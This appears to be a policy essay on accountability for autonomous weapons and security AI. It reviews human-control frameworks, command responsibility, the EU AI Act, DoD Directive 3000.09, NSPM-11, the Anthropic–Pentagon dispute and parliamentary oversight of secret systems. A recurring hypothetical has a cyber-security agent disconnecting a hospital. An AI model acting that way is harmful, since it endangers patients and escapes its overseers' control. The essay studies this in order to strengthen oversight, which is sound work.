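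By Crootof's account, the Aegis combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* mislabelled an Iranian passenger jet as a fighter in 1988. The crew authorised it to fire despite data suggesting that the aircraft was no threat, and 290 people died. Iran sued, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault or publicly punished anyone. Crootof suspects that states resist moral blame more than they resist paying, so a separate word for violations without guilt might make them more willing to accept responsibility.

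Victims would also need a court. In 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so Crootof suggests a special tribunal where independent representatives could sue on victims' behalf. Zigane notes that every state may invoke another's responsibility for breaking the basic rules of war, because states owe these obligations to the whole international community. But alliances and the arms trade make states reluctant to do so.

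### Designing control into the system

Another group of philosophers wants to prevent the gap by keeping machines under "meaningful human control". *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) builds on a framework by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. Their framework has two conditions, tracking and tracing, and does not require a person to approve each attack.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant to the situation and to the facts they depend on. Suppose a commander would not attack a building with children in it. The weapon tracks this reason only if it would detect children whenever they were present and hold its fire. Good test results are not enough to establish this. One image classifier learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

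The tracing condition requires that a system's actions lead back to at least one designer or user who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The condition fails if the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do.

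The cyber-security agent that cut off a hospital in the earlier hypothetical case would probably fail both tests. It reacts to network traffic and cannot tell whether surgeons need the connection. The engineer understands the threshold, but the minister expects to be blamed. Giving the agent a list of essential services and explaining its error rates to the minister would help with both problems.

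A system under this kind of control can still be used wrongly. A commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions. Veluwenkamp finds an ambiguity in existing work on the idea, and the definition of tracking does leave open whose reasons count. In a secret programme, the reasons of the commander, the legislature and the person under surveillance may conflict. Crootof adds that a well-tested weapon may still cause a serious violation after an operator makes an informed decision to use it. A court could not then convict the person in control, even though everyone would know who that was.

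### Blaming the nearest operator

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human operator nearest to a technological system takes the blame for a failure that they could barely control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system at the operator's expense.

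One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves, and the designers had built a control room that misled its users. Her cases show that blame can be misplaced in this way, but not how often this happens.

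A security organisation can create a moral crumple zone by adding a human approver to satisfy its critics. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns sensor data into icons marking aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision but has only seconds and relies on the icons. Likewise, a duty officer with thirty seconds to confirm a disconnection would approve it only formally. Before blaming such a person, a forum should ask whether they had enough time and information to disagree with the machine, and whether they could have stopped it.

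### How opacity damages each step of accountability

A forum can answer those questions only if it can find out what happened. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), public administration scholar Madalina Busuioc examines how opaque algorithms affect each step of accountability as Bovens defines it: informing a forum, answering its questions and facing its judgement.

Learning systems are hard to inspect, and suppliers may also claim trade secrecy, so the agency can know less about a system than its contractor does, and the forum that holds the agency to account can know less than either. Officials struggle to justify results they cannot interpret. A second program can generate an explanation afterwards, but it may misdescribe how the first one reached its result. A forum that cannot tell whether an error came from the data, the model or the official who relied on it has no sound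 basis for deciding who should face consequences or what to fix. Busuioc therefore favours models that people can interpret from the start, at least where the stakes are high.

Blanchard and Taddeo treat explainability and accountability as one set of challenges for intelligence analysis. Security clearance lets an auditor examine the classified process, which is the outer part of the double black box, but does not reveal how the model inside it works. Agencies often choose which model to buy, so an official who could have had an interpretable one has a poor excuse for being unable to explain the result.

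### What a commander must have known

Under the criminal law doctrine of command responsibility, as Crootof sets it out, a superior may be guilty when a subordinate commits a crime if the superior had effective control over that person, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. The doctrine fits software badly because software forms no intent and so commits no crime, a commander cannot punish it, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it.

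The knowledge requirement causes further difficulty. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) discusses the appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, before the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial judges had read "had reason to know" as "should have known". The appeal judges reversed this and rejected negligence as a basis for guilt. They held that a superior must have had information available that put him on notice of his subordinates' offences. In the later case of Pavle Strugar, the tribunal held that this information must be "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry".

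Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is stricter on military commanders. It covers those who knew or, given the circumstances at the time, "should have known". A commander who never asked for a unit's incident reports might escape conviction under the Blaškić test but not under Article 28. Civilian superiors, such as the head of an intelligence agency, are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Even the stricter rule for commanders requires that their forces committed a crime, so it does not solve the problem that software cannot commit one.

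Malik and colleagues also quote the Blaškić judges as saying that it is not enough to know of some risk, however low. The judges were discussing a different form of guilt, that of a commander who orders an act. They held that such a commander is guilty only if aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime would follow. This is arguably the better test for autonomous weapons, because a commander orders their deployment.

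Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks a civilian vehicle once in a thousand missions. An officer who launches it once runs a risk of 0.1 per cent, which is nowhere near a substantial likelihood. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one in a thousand missions is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

The general who approves all thousand missions should therefore expect a mistake, as should a general who approves a thousand artillery strikes. But foreseeing that some attack will go wrong is different from knowing that a particular attack will hit civilians. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) makes a related distinction between causing harm and being legally responsible for it. Legal responsibility requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. Crootof argues that if a capacity for error alone counted as notice, commanders would always be on notice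 about their human soldiers too.

It is unsettled whether a report of an unlawful attack by one weapon puts commanders on notice about that weapon alone or about every weapon of the same model. If they all run the same software, notice about every weapon is much more plausible. A commander who had such reports and kept using the weapons could be reckless, and therefore directly guilty. The Blaškić test gives commanders a reason not to look for failures, but a "should have known" standard would partly remove it. Crootof nevertheless opposes extending war crimes to negligence because she fears this would undermine the moral authority of international criminal law.

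### Blame, liability, answerability and the duty to correct

People use the word "responsible" for at least four things, and the absence of human approval affects each of them differently.

A person can be blamed only if they were at fault and had enough knowledge and control. If nobody approved the particular decision, someone can be blamed only for a different one, such as buying the system, skipping a test or leaving it switched on after a warning. In Crootof's hard case there is no such fault, so nobody can be blamed.

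Legislators can impose liability, the obligation to compensate, on whoever uses the system, even when no one is at fault. A statute could require the cyber-security centre to pay for every needless disconnection, even if the engineer was not careless. Victims of a foreign strike are far less likely to be compensated unless a state volunteers payment or accepts a court's jurisdiction.

Answerability here means that a person or agency has a duty to explain, not just that outsiders can inspect logs. An organisation preserves answerability if it has named someone to give the explanation and kept an adequate audit trail. That person need not have been present when the system acted. Malik and colleagues propose starting the process early, by notifying a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorisation. If the model is opaque, the official may still be unable to say why the system acted as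 it did in a particular case.

The duty to correct is the most robust of the four because it applies even when no one was at fault. An agency that has wrongly flagged a traveller should clear the record, even if its staff did everything properly. An agency cannot bring back someone killed in a strike, but it can suspend the weapon and check other weapons for the same fault. If the agency learns of the fault and leaves the weapon in service, a person has made that decision and can be to blame for the next death.

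## What the written rules require and whom they exempt

The rules that bind an agency determine whether it must look for faults in its software and whom it must tell about them. Most public bodies must follow general rules on automated decisions, but security organisations are often exempt and follow rules that their own ministries wrote.

### What ordinary public bodies must do

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making is among the most detailed of the general rules. Before a federal department uses an automated system, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the project at one of four impact levels, and publish the result. It must tell people beforehand that software will play a part in the decision, and afterwards it must explain the outcome and how to challenge it. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

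The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes similar duties for "high-risk" uses, which include many policing and border control tasks as well as deciding who receives benefits. A public body must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, assign trained people to oversee it, inform those affected and register it in an EU database. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as policing.

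In the United States, a memorandum issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, ensure that a human can intervene and offer people an appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual safeguards. Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, is more general. It requires states to manage risks and provide remedies but lets them choose how.

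Rules like Canada's would have required the cyber-security centre in the hypothetical case to assess, before switching on its agent, how a disconnection would affect a hospital.

### The exemption clauses

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whatever kind of body uses the system, so it can cover a contractor as well as an army. The word "exclusively" narrows it. According to the Act's preamble, a military system comes under the Act if someone later uses it for policing or public security, even temporarily. A border agency that borrowed an army's image-recognition software would therefore have to comply.

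The Act covers police and border agencies, but on easier terms. They register most of their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the database that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can read. A separate 2016 EU directive on police data requires states to prohibit fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention.

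It is less clear whether the security exemption covers a cyber-security centre. If the centre's agent protects hospitals from ordinary criminals as well as from hostile states, its purpose may not be exclusively national security. But the preamble also states that components used solely for cyber-security are not safety components of critical infrastructure, so the agent might not count as high-risk. The centre would then have none of the duties described above when it disconnected hospitals, even if the security exemption did not apply.

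The Council of Europe's convention does not cover national defence. A state "shall not be required to apply" it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights.

The American and Canadian exemptions depend on the type of system. M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, which federal law defines to include systems for intelligence work, commanding forces and controlling weapons. The definition excludes systems for routine administration, so the Pentagon's payroll software is not exempt merely because the Pentagon runs it. Canada's directive also exempts national security systems.

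Security work can reasonably be treated separately, because EU countries kept responsibility for national security when they wrote the Union's treaties and some details have to stay secret. But secrecy does not prevent security bodies from writing an impact assessment, since a supervisor with clearance could read it in private. Most of these clauses nonetheless remove all of the duties together. Security bodies are then bound only by other law, such as surveillance statutes and human rights treaties, and by their own rules.

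### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" human judgment

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the best known of these internal rules. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites a 2018 US government paper according to which "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. According to the primer, human judgment means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in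 the loop" had never appeared in the department's policy, and the revised text does not include it either.

A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone to a chosen area for an hour, knowing what it can and cannot recognise, could therefore comply without seeing the target. But a forum has no minimum level against which to judge the commander, so it would have to rely on the directive's more concrete requirements. Operators need training and an interface they can easily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and retest it when its software changes. The technology must also be transparent to, and auditable by, "relevant personnel", which excludes everyone outside the department.

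The directive requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failure, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level. This is sensible, because a weapon could reach the lowest level by never firing. But the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable, so somebody has to choose one, as with the threshold for cutting off a hospital.

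Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons outside the defensive exceptions twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Both approvals must come from the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The under secretary for research and engineering must also give the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. At the first review, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. At the second, they check that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. A substantial change to the algorithm, target set or environment can require both approvals again.

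This gives a forum named people to question, which partly addresses the worry about a responsibility gap. But all the signatories work for the department, and some oversee the development and purchase of its weapons. Staff who consider their programme exempt must document why before development and again before fielding, so an auditor has a record to examine. A working group of department staff advises on doubtful cases when a military service asks.

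The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A provision of the defence act for 2026, the U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the secretary to notify Congress of such waivers. Earlier acts require the secretary to explain any change to the directive within 30 days and to report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The public learns much less. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

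Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 text ran to 24 pages, up from 15 in the 2012 original, and added the working group and a flowchart but no major new limits. The White House's order of 5 June 2026 gave the department until 3 September to update the directive and requires a review every year. It is not clear whether the department met that deadline. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary about the risks a rapid rewrite could pose to American and allied forces. He asked what would offset those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

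### The dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone activates it. CSIS objects that officials still apply this test to individual drones, although the software directing hundreds of drones may soon choose what each of them strikes. It would therefore extend the definition to "any agent" that passes the test, whether in a munition or in command software. CSIS wants the update for military advantage as well as safety, and calls for the armed forces to start experimenting with autonomy now.

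Just Security's commentary on the definitions favours a more modest update than the one CSIS proposes, and there is good reason for caution. CSIS expects its change to cover every agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. Read literally, that could include a program that only ranks intelligence reports. Three of the department's most senior officials cannot review every update to every such program, so they might approve most updates unread.

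The proposal would work better if the level of review depended on whether the software makes the decision. Software that assigns a target to a drone, which then attacks unless somebody objects, should go through the senior review whether it runs on the drone or in a headquarters. Software that only suggests targets to an officer could require testing and record-keeping but not the three signatures. That distinction holds only if the officer has the time and information to reject a suggestion. It also leaves out the cyber-security centre's agent, which is a cyberspace capability.

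### Britain and Australia

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, as internal rules in November 2024. JSP 936 applies to AI across defence, including non-weapon software such as the analysis tools that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Teams must assess a system's ethical risks throughout its life, and each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This phrase is as flexible as the American one.

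Australia's policy on the responsible use of AI in government does not apply to the defence portfolio or the national intelligence community. At UN talks in 2019, Australia described its approach to autonomous weapons as a "system of control". People constrain a weapon at successive stages, through its design, legal review, testing, training, rules of engagement and orders for the particular mission. No single stage has to provide all the control. This is realistic, but it can make it harder to identify who is accountable for a failure, since the people at each stage may have relied on the other stages.

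Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires both countries to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its directive requires a legal review too. None of these reviews has to be published, and a lawful weapon may still be a poor choice for a particular attack.

### How American policy changed between 2024 and 2026

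In October 2024 the Biden administration issued the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25), along with a framework that partly filled the gap left by exemptions in the civilian rules. The framework prohibited some uses, such as letting AI make the final decision on a person's asylum status or removing human control from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, including some that track people by biometrics, agencies had to assess risks, test the system, train its operators and keep an inventory. Agency officials could grant waivers, and people outside the government gained no right to enforce the framework, but an inspector general could have checked an agency's conduct against it.

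The Department of Defense changed direction in January 2026 with a new AI strategy that called for a wartime footing and an "AI first" force, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The department had previously defined "responsible AI" through five principles, including that people can trace how a system works and deactivate it if it misbehaves. The strategy added that responsible AI should use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. The department is therefore meant to avoid vendor restrictions that had been one possible safeguard.

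President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, went further and revoked NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It replaced the detailed prohibitions with a ban on national security agencies using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. The surveillance clause adds little, because unlawful surveillance was already illegal. The 2024 framework had prohibited specific practices, so an auditor could identify a breach without first settling a dispute about surveillance law.

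The White House also ordered new safeguards. Agencies had to standardise how they test AI within 120 days. Within 90 days, officials had to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems that stayed as close as possible to civilian guidance such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". If that policy includes impact assessments and human oversight, it could restore much of what the exemption removes. A classified annex was due on the same schedule. There may be good reasons to keep it secret, but outsiders cannot check whether agencies follow its rules.

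Contractors face more specific demands. They must give up any off switch, and they must not be able to materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly defies the policy, agency heads can delay ending its contract for up to a year, but they must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The rule extends to subcontractors. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the memorandum's principles will become contract terms.

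The White House argues in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the armed forces can have the best commercial AI quickly while keeping clear lines of accountability. Nguyen, in his part of the assessment with Horowitz, largely accepts this. He points out that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, and that agencies will now test models themselves, whereas the Biden administration relied on voluntary testing through a civilian standards body. The privacy group EPIC disagrees, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the promises about constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service".

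Nguyen is right that in-house testing could be more demanding than a voluntary scheme, and testers with clearance can try a model on real missions. But testing only establishes whether a system works as intended. The 2024 prohibitions banned some uses however well the system worked, so even a very accurate program for deciding asylum claims would have been forbidden.

### A command for autonomous warfare

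The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, raises the question of who will apply these rules. He had already ordered a single manager for unmanned systems in July, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). The Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion, according to CSIS.

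Vincent obtained the memo that sets the new command's timetable. Officials are to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by the end of December 2026 and send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The powers would include buying equipment and other "service-like authorities", which normally belong to the army, navy or air force. The approved mission is to integrate the forces with industry, build cheap unmanned systems quickly and win "the cost exchange".

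Directive 3000.09 applies to all combatant commands, so it would bind the new Autonomous Warfare Command. Under the 2023 text, the secretaries of the military departments and the heads of defence agencies must submit weapons for senior review. The only combatant commander with that duty is the head of Special Operations Command, which already has service-like powers. If the Autonomous Warfare Command develops its own weapons, the directive should explicitly give its commander the same duty. Otherwise the command and the services could each assume that the other had submitted a weapon.

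Congress could attach that duty to the new powers. If the defense secretary instead creates the command by delegating existing authority, the officials who want the weapons quickly will also decide what review the weapons must undergo.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon: who may set the limits?

Anthropic's terms barred the use of its model Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. In February and March, the Pentagon retaliated by designating the company a supply-chain risk and turning to other vendors.

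The government's case rests on its democratic mandate, because voters can remove a president but not a company's directors. A supplier that decides which lawful operations its product may support is making part of the country's defence policy, and the officials who must answer for an operation then lack full control over how they carry it out. The disagreement may also arise during a war. CSIS similarly wants the military to own the software that coordinates drones, so that no chief executive's decision can affect it.

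On the other side, a company is normally free to refuse to sell its product for a purpose it considers dangerous, and it often knows the product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. Its terms apply only to its product, so a government that dislikes them can buy another. "Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it appears. Many of the specific restrictions on autonomous weapons come from Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite, so it could loosen the contract's limits without the company's agreement.

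Both sides' arguments are stronger if they distinguish a contractual limit from an off switch. A company that can disable a model during an operation has power over soldiers' lives, and the government has good reason to refuse that. A contract term does not give the company that power, because if the government broke the term, the company could only ask a court to decide the matter. A vendor could give up all technical control over a deployed model and still keep the term.

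The courts have reached conflicting results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. Both rulings can be correct because they concern different laws. The constitutional restrictions on such designations do not determine who should decide what limits apply to autonomous weapons.

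Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment identifies who should set the limits as the unresolved question, and Nguyen answers that Congress should. That is the most persuasive position. A vendor's terms have no input legitimacy, and they stop applying when the agency changes supplier. The executive has a mandate, but it should not alone interpret the limits on its own surveillance. A statute would bind every supplier and agency and give courts and committees a standard to apply. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but until Congress enacts such limits, a vendor's refusal may be one of the few outside checks on these uses.

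### The rules side by side

| Rule | Main duty | Exemption | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rights assessment, human oversight, notice and registration for high-risk uses | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes; non-public registration for police and border agencies | National supervisors and courts |
| Council of Europe convention | Risk management and remedies | National defence entirely; national security, if the activity respects international law and democratic institutions | Each state's own oversight bodies; a conference of member states reviews progress |
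| US memorandum M-25-21 | Testing, impact assessment, human oversight and appeal for high-impact uses | AI in national security systems; waivers by chief AI officers | Agencies themselves, under the budget office |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Published impact assessment, notice, explanation, human decision at high impact levels | National security systems | Departments and the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued it |
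| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Appropriate human judgment, testing, two senior approvals | Cyberspace capabilities and non-weapons entirely; some defensive weapons from senior review; urgent waivers | Department officials; Congress receives notices and reports |
| Britain's JSP 936 | Ethical risk assessment and a named senior officer | None for military AI as a class | The Ministry of Defence |
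| Australia's system of control | Constraints at each stage from design to mission orders | Defence is outside the government-wide AI policy | The defence department and military chain of command |
| NSPM-11 | Testing, controllability, no unlawful surveillance, no vendor off switches | Exceptions of up to a year for contractors | Agency heads and commanders, under the president |

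## How legislatures and watchdogs oversee secret automated decisions

A statutory limit on automated decisions has little effect unless someone outside the agency can check whether it complies. Journalists, campaigners and aggrieved citizens do much of this checking on most public bodies, but security organisations shut most of these people out. That leaves a few parliamentary committees and expert watchdogs whose members are allowed to read secret files, and even they often have no right to examine a particular operation.

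### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, coined the phrase "double black box" for an opaque algorithm inside a classified process. The outer box is secrecy, and even many insiders cannot see into it. Deeks explained in a 2025 Lawfare podcast interview that a Justice Department lawyer cleared for a case about nuclear secrets is not cleared for counter-terrorism operations elsewhere.

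*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, describes how government secrecy and the opacity of AI together hamper Congress. Legislators may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much it did by itself, or whether officials relied on AI for a key intelligence report. Without this information, they cannot tell which incidents deserve investigation. Government lawyers struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially when a contractor trained it. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an extract from the book, adds that officials who know little about the technology are poorly placed to test the values that engineers build into it.

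Speed makes cyber operations harder for legislatures to oversee. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, mentions a Defense Department tool called Tutelage that inspects three million packets of data per second to block attacks. No person could do that, and few legislators would object to automating it. But if such a tool could also strike back, legislators might learn of an exchange of cyberattacks with another country only after it had ended. Deeks expects foreign and justice ministries to lose influence too, because the defence ministry owns the tools.

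A committee's questions can get past government secrecy, but Deeks concedes that they cannot directly reveal how an algorithm reaches its decisions. She sees two indirect routes. If legislators regularly ask why a system chose one target over another, officials have a reason to obtain systems that give explanations. Congress can also withhold money until a system reaches a set level of accuracy. The second route is more dependable, because a committee can judge an error rate without understanding the algorithm, provided that the agency counts its errors honestly.

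### A statute modelled on covert action

American law already has a procedure for one kind of dangerous secret decision, the covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad while hiding its own role. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to first determine that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. Congress adopted the present rules after several scandals, including the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels.

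Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposes a similar framework statute for high-risk AI. The statute would first define the tools it covers, including those that could by themselves start an armed conflict, launch nuclear weapons or use physical force; those that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people; and those whose discovery by an adversary could cause dangerous tensions. The common test is a significant risk of loss of life, or a foreseeable risk of serious damage to diplomatic or military relations if the tool were exposed.

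Before an agency could use such a tool, the president would have to sign an "AI Determination" briefly describing the tool and naming the agencies allowed to use it. The president would also have to conclude that using the tool is necessary for national security and would not violate the Constitution or American law, and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Deeks expects this to make officials from several departments debate each tool first, as government lawyers already do with draft findings on covert action.

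The president would then have a short period to notify certain congressional committees. After that, the committees would have to be kept "fully and currently informed" about the tool, including significant failures and significant changes in how agencies use it. Deeks also suggests a ban on uses that are intended or highly likely to influence American politics or public opinion, which would restrict deepfakes that are made for foreign audiences but might spread in the United States.

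According to Patel, the version of the statute in Deeks's book would also prohibit AI in nuclear command and control and create a joint congressional committee on AI. In her Just Security essay, Deeks proposes giving this committee a permanent staff so that it can serve as an in-house think tank. If Congress cannot agree on the whole statute, she thinks it should at least require reports.

Patel objects that rules on covert action and war presuppose separate, identifiable actions, whereas a system that supports battlefield commanders may run continuously. The 2023 proposal partly avoids this problem because the president approves a tool rather than each of its decisions, and the duty to report failures covers what happens after approval. But it does not specify how much an update must change a tool before the president has to approve it again. If the software retrains every week, as the agent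 in the hospital case did, the agency will usually be the one to decide which changes are significant.

Requiring the president's signature places responsibility on someone voters can remove, but the definition might cover dozens of tools, and a president who signs dozens of documents will not read them closely. Deeks allows for cabinet members to sign instead. That would probably work better for tools that inform detentions, while the president could still sign for the few that might start a war. In a March 2026 lecture, however, Deeks again recommended that the president sign off on high-risk uses, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

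### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways in which legislators supervise agencies. In police-patrol oversight, they inspect an agency's work to look for violations, which also discourages misconduct. In fire-alarm oversight, they wait until a citizen, interest group, journalist or whistleblower complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that legislators rationally prefer fire alarms because others do most of the searching, which saves legislators time. On this view, a parliament that rarely inspects a farm ministry may still control it well, because farmers complain.

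Most of the people who would complain about a government decision cannot do so when it is secret. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008) quotes Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who contrasted intelligence with the Walter Reed military hospital, whose failures were exposed by newspaper reporters. Intelligence has far fewer journalists, interest groups and academics watching it. When *The New York Times* revealed in 2005 that the National Security Agency was monitoring international calls and emails without warrants, Congress depended on government insiders who had talked to reporters. Insiders who do this take a serious risk, and agencies have responded to leaks with investigations and attacks on the leaker's character.

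Secrecy weakens patrols too, because legislators gain little from work they cannot talk about. In an interview with Farrell, the political scientist Amy Zegart said that serving on an intelligence committee does not help anyone get elected. The House also limits how long members may serve on its intelligence committee, so they leave just as they are becoming familiar with the agencies. When the committee tries to cut a failing programme, the agency can ask the separate appropriations committee to restore the money. Grossman and Simon quote a former senator who said that intelligence officials answer questions, "but you have to ask the right questions". Their evidence comes largely from a few former committee members and is almost twenty years old, but Zegart, who has studied these committees for years, describes much the same weaknesses.

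Autonomous decisions also deprive overseers of warnings from staff. Analysts who choose whom to watch can go to an inspector or a committee if they think the choices are unlawful. But when software chooses, perhaps nobody sees the individual choices, and the engineers who maintain it may know nothing about the people it selects.

Automatic reports could make up for some of the missing witnesses to automated decisions. A law could require an agency to tell a committee whenever a system selects far more people than its testers predicted or officials reverse more than a set share of its decisions. The agency would control these reports, so someone else would still have to inspect the logs from time to time.

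### Six committees and the operations they may not examine

Malik and colleagues compared six parliamentary oversight bodies in October 2026. They wanted to know whether these bodies could receive a report on one particular deployment of an autonomous cyber weapon. They scored each body on five dimensions:

- whether a statute gives it access to secret material
- whether it can compel people to give evidence
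- whether it can meet in closed session
- whether it can publish a finding
- whether its mandate covers AI and cyber operations

Britain, the United States, Germany, France and Australia have bodies that can obtain at least some secrets by law and discuss them in private. India's defence committee has neither power. But the statutes that grant access to secrets often exclude particular operations, whether past, current or planned. Governments accepted legislators' access on the understanding that legislators would not second-guess an operation under way. Malik and colleagues count at most one of the six countries as having a body that could lawfully be notified of a particular deployment today. That country is the United States, whose intelligence committees could be notified only if the deployment were part of a covert action.

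Countries restrict legislative oversight of security operations to different degrees. Australia's joint committee cannot review particular agency operations, whether past, current or proposed. French law withholds information about current operations and the instructions that the authorities gave for them, which would include the authorisation for an autonomous weapon. Germany's parliamentary control panel supervises three intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units, and the government may refuse to give it information about those services that touches the core of the government's own executive responsibility.

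In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee can take up an operational matter only if it and the prime minister are both satisfied that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation. This gives the prime minister a veto over scrutiny of the government. There are two exceptions. The committee may also consider an operation if the prime minister asks it to, or if it confines itself to information that the agencies volunteer. Existing law therefore allows the government to notify the committee of an autonomous deployment, but gives the committee no right to be told.

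Canada's committee of parliamentarians faces a milder restriction. It may review any national security activity unless the operation is ongoing and the minister decides that a review would be injurious to national security. The minister must give reasons, and the restriction ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues recommend this model to other countries. It works less well for software that runs indefinitely, because the "ongoing operation" might never end. Requiring the minister to justify the restriction again after a set period would help.

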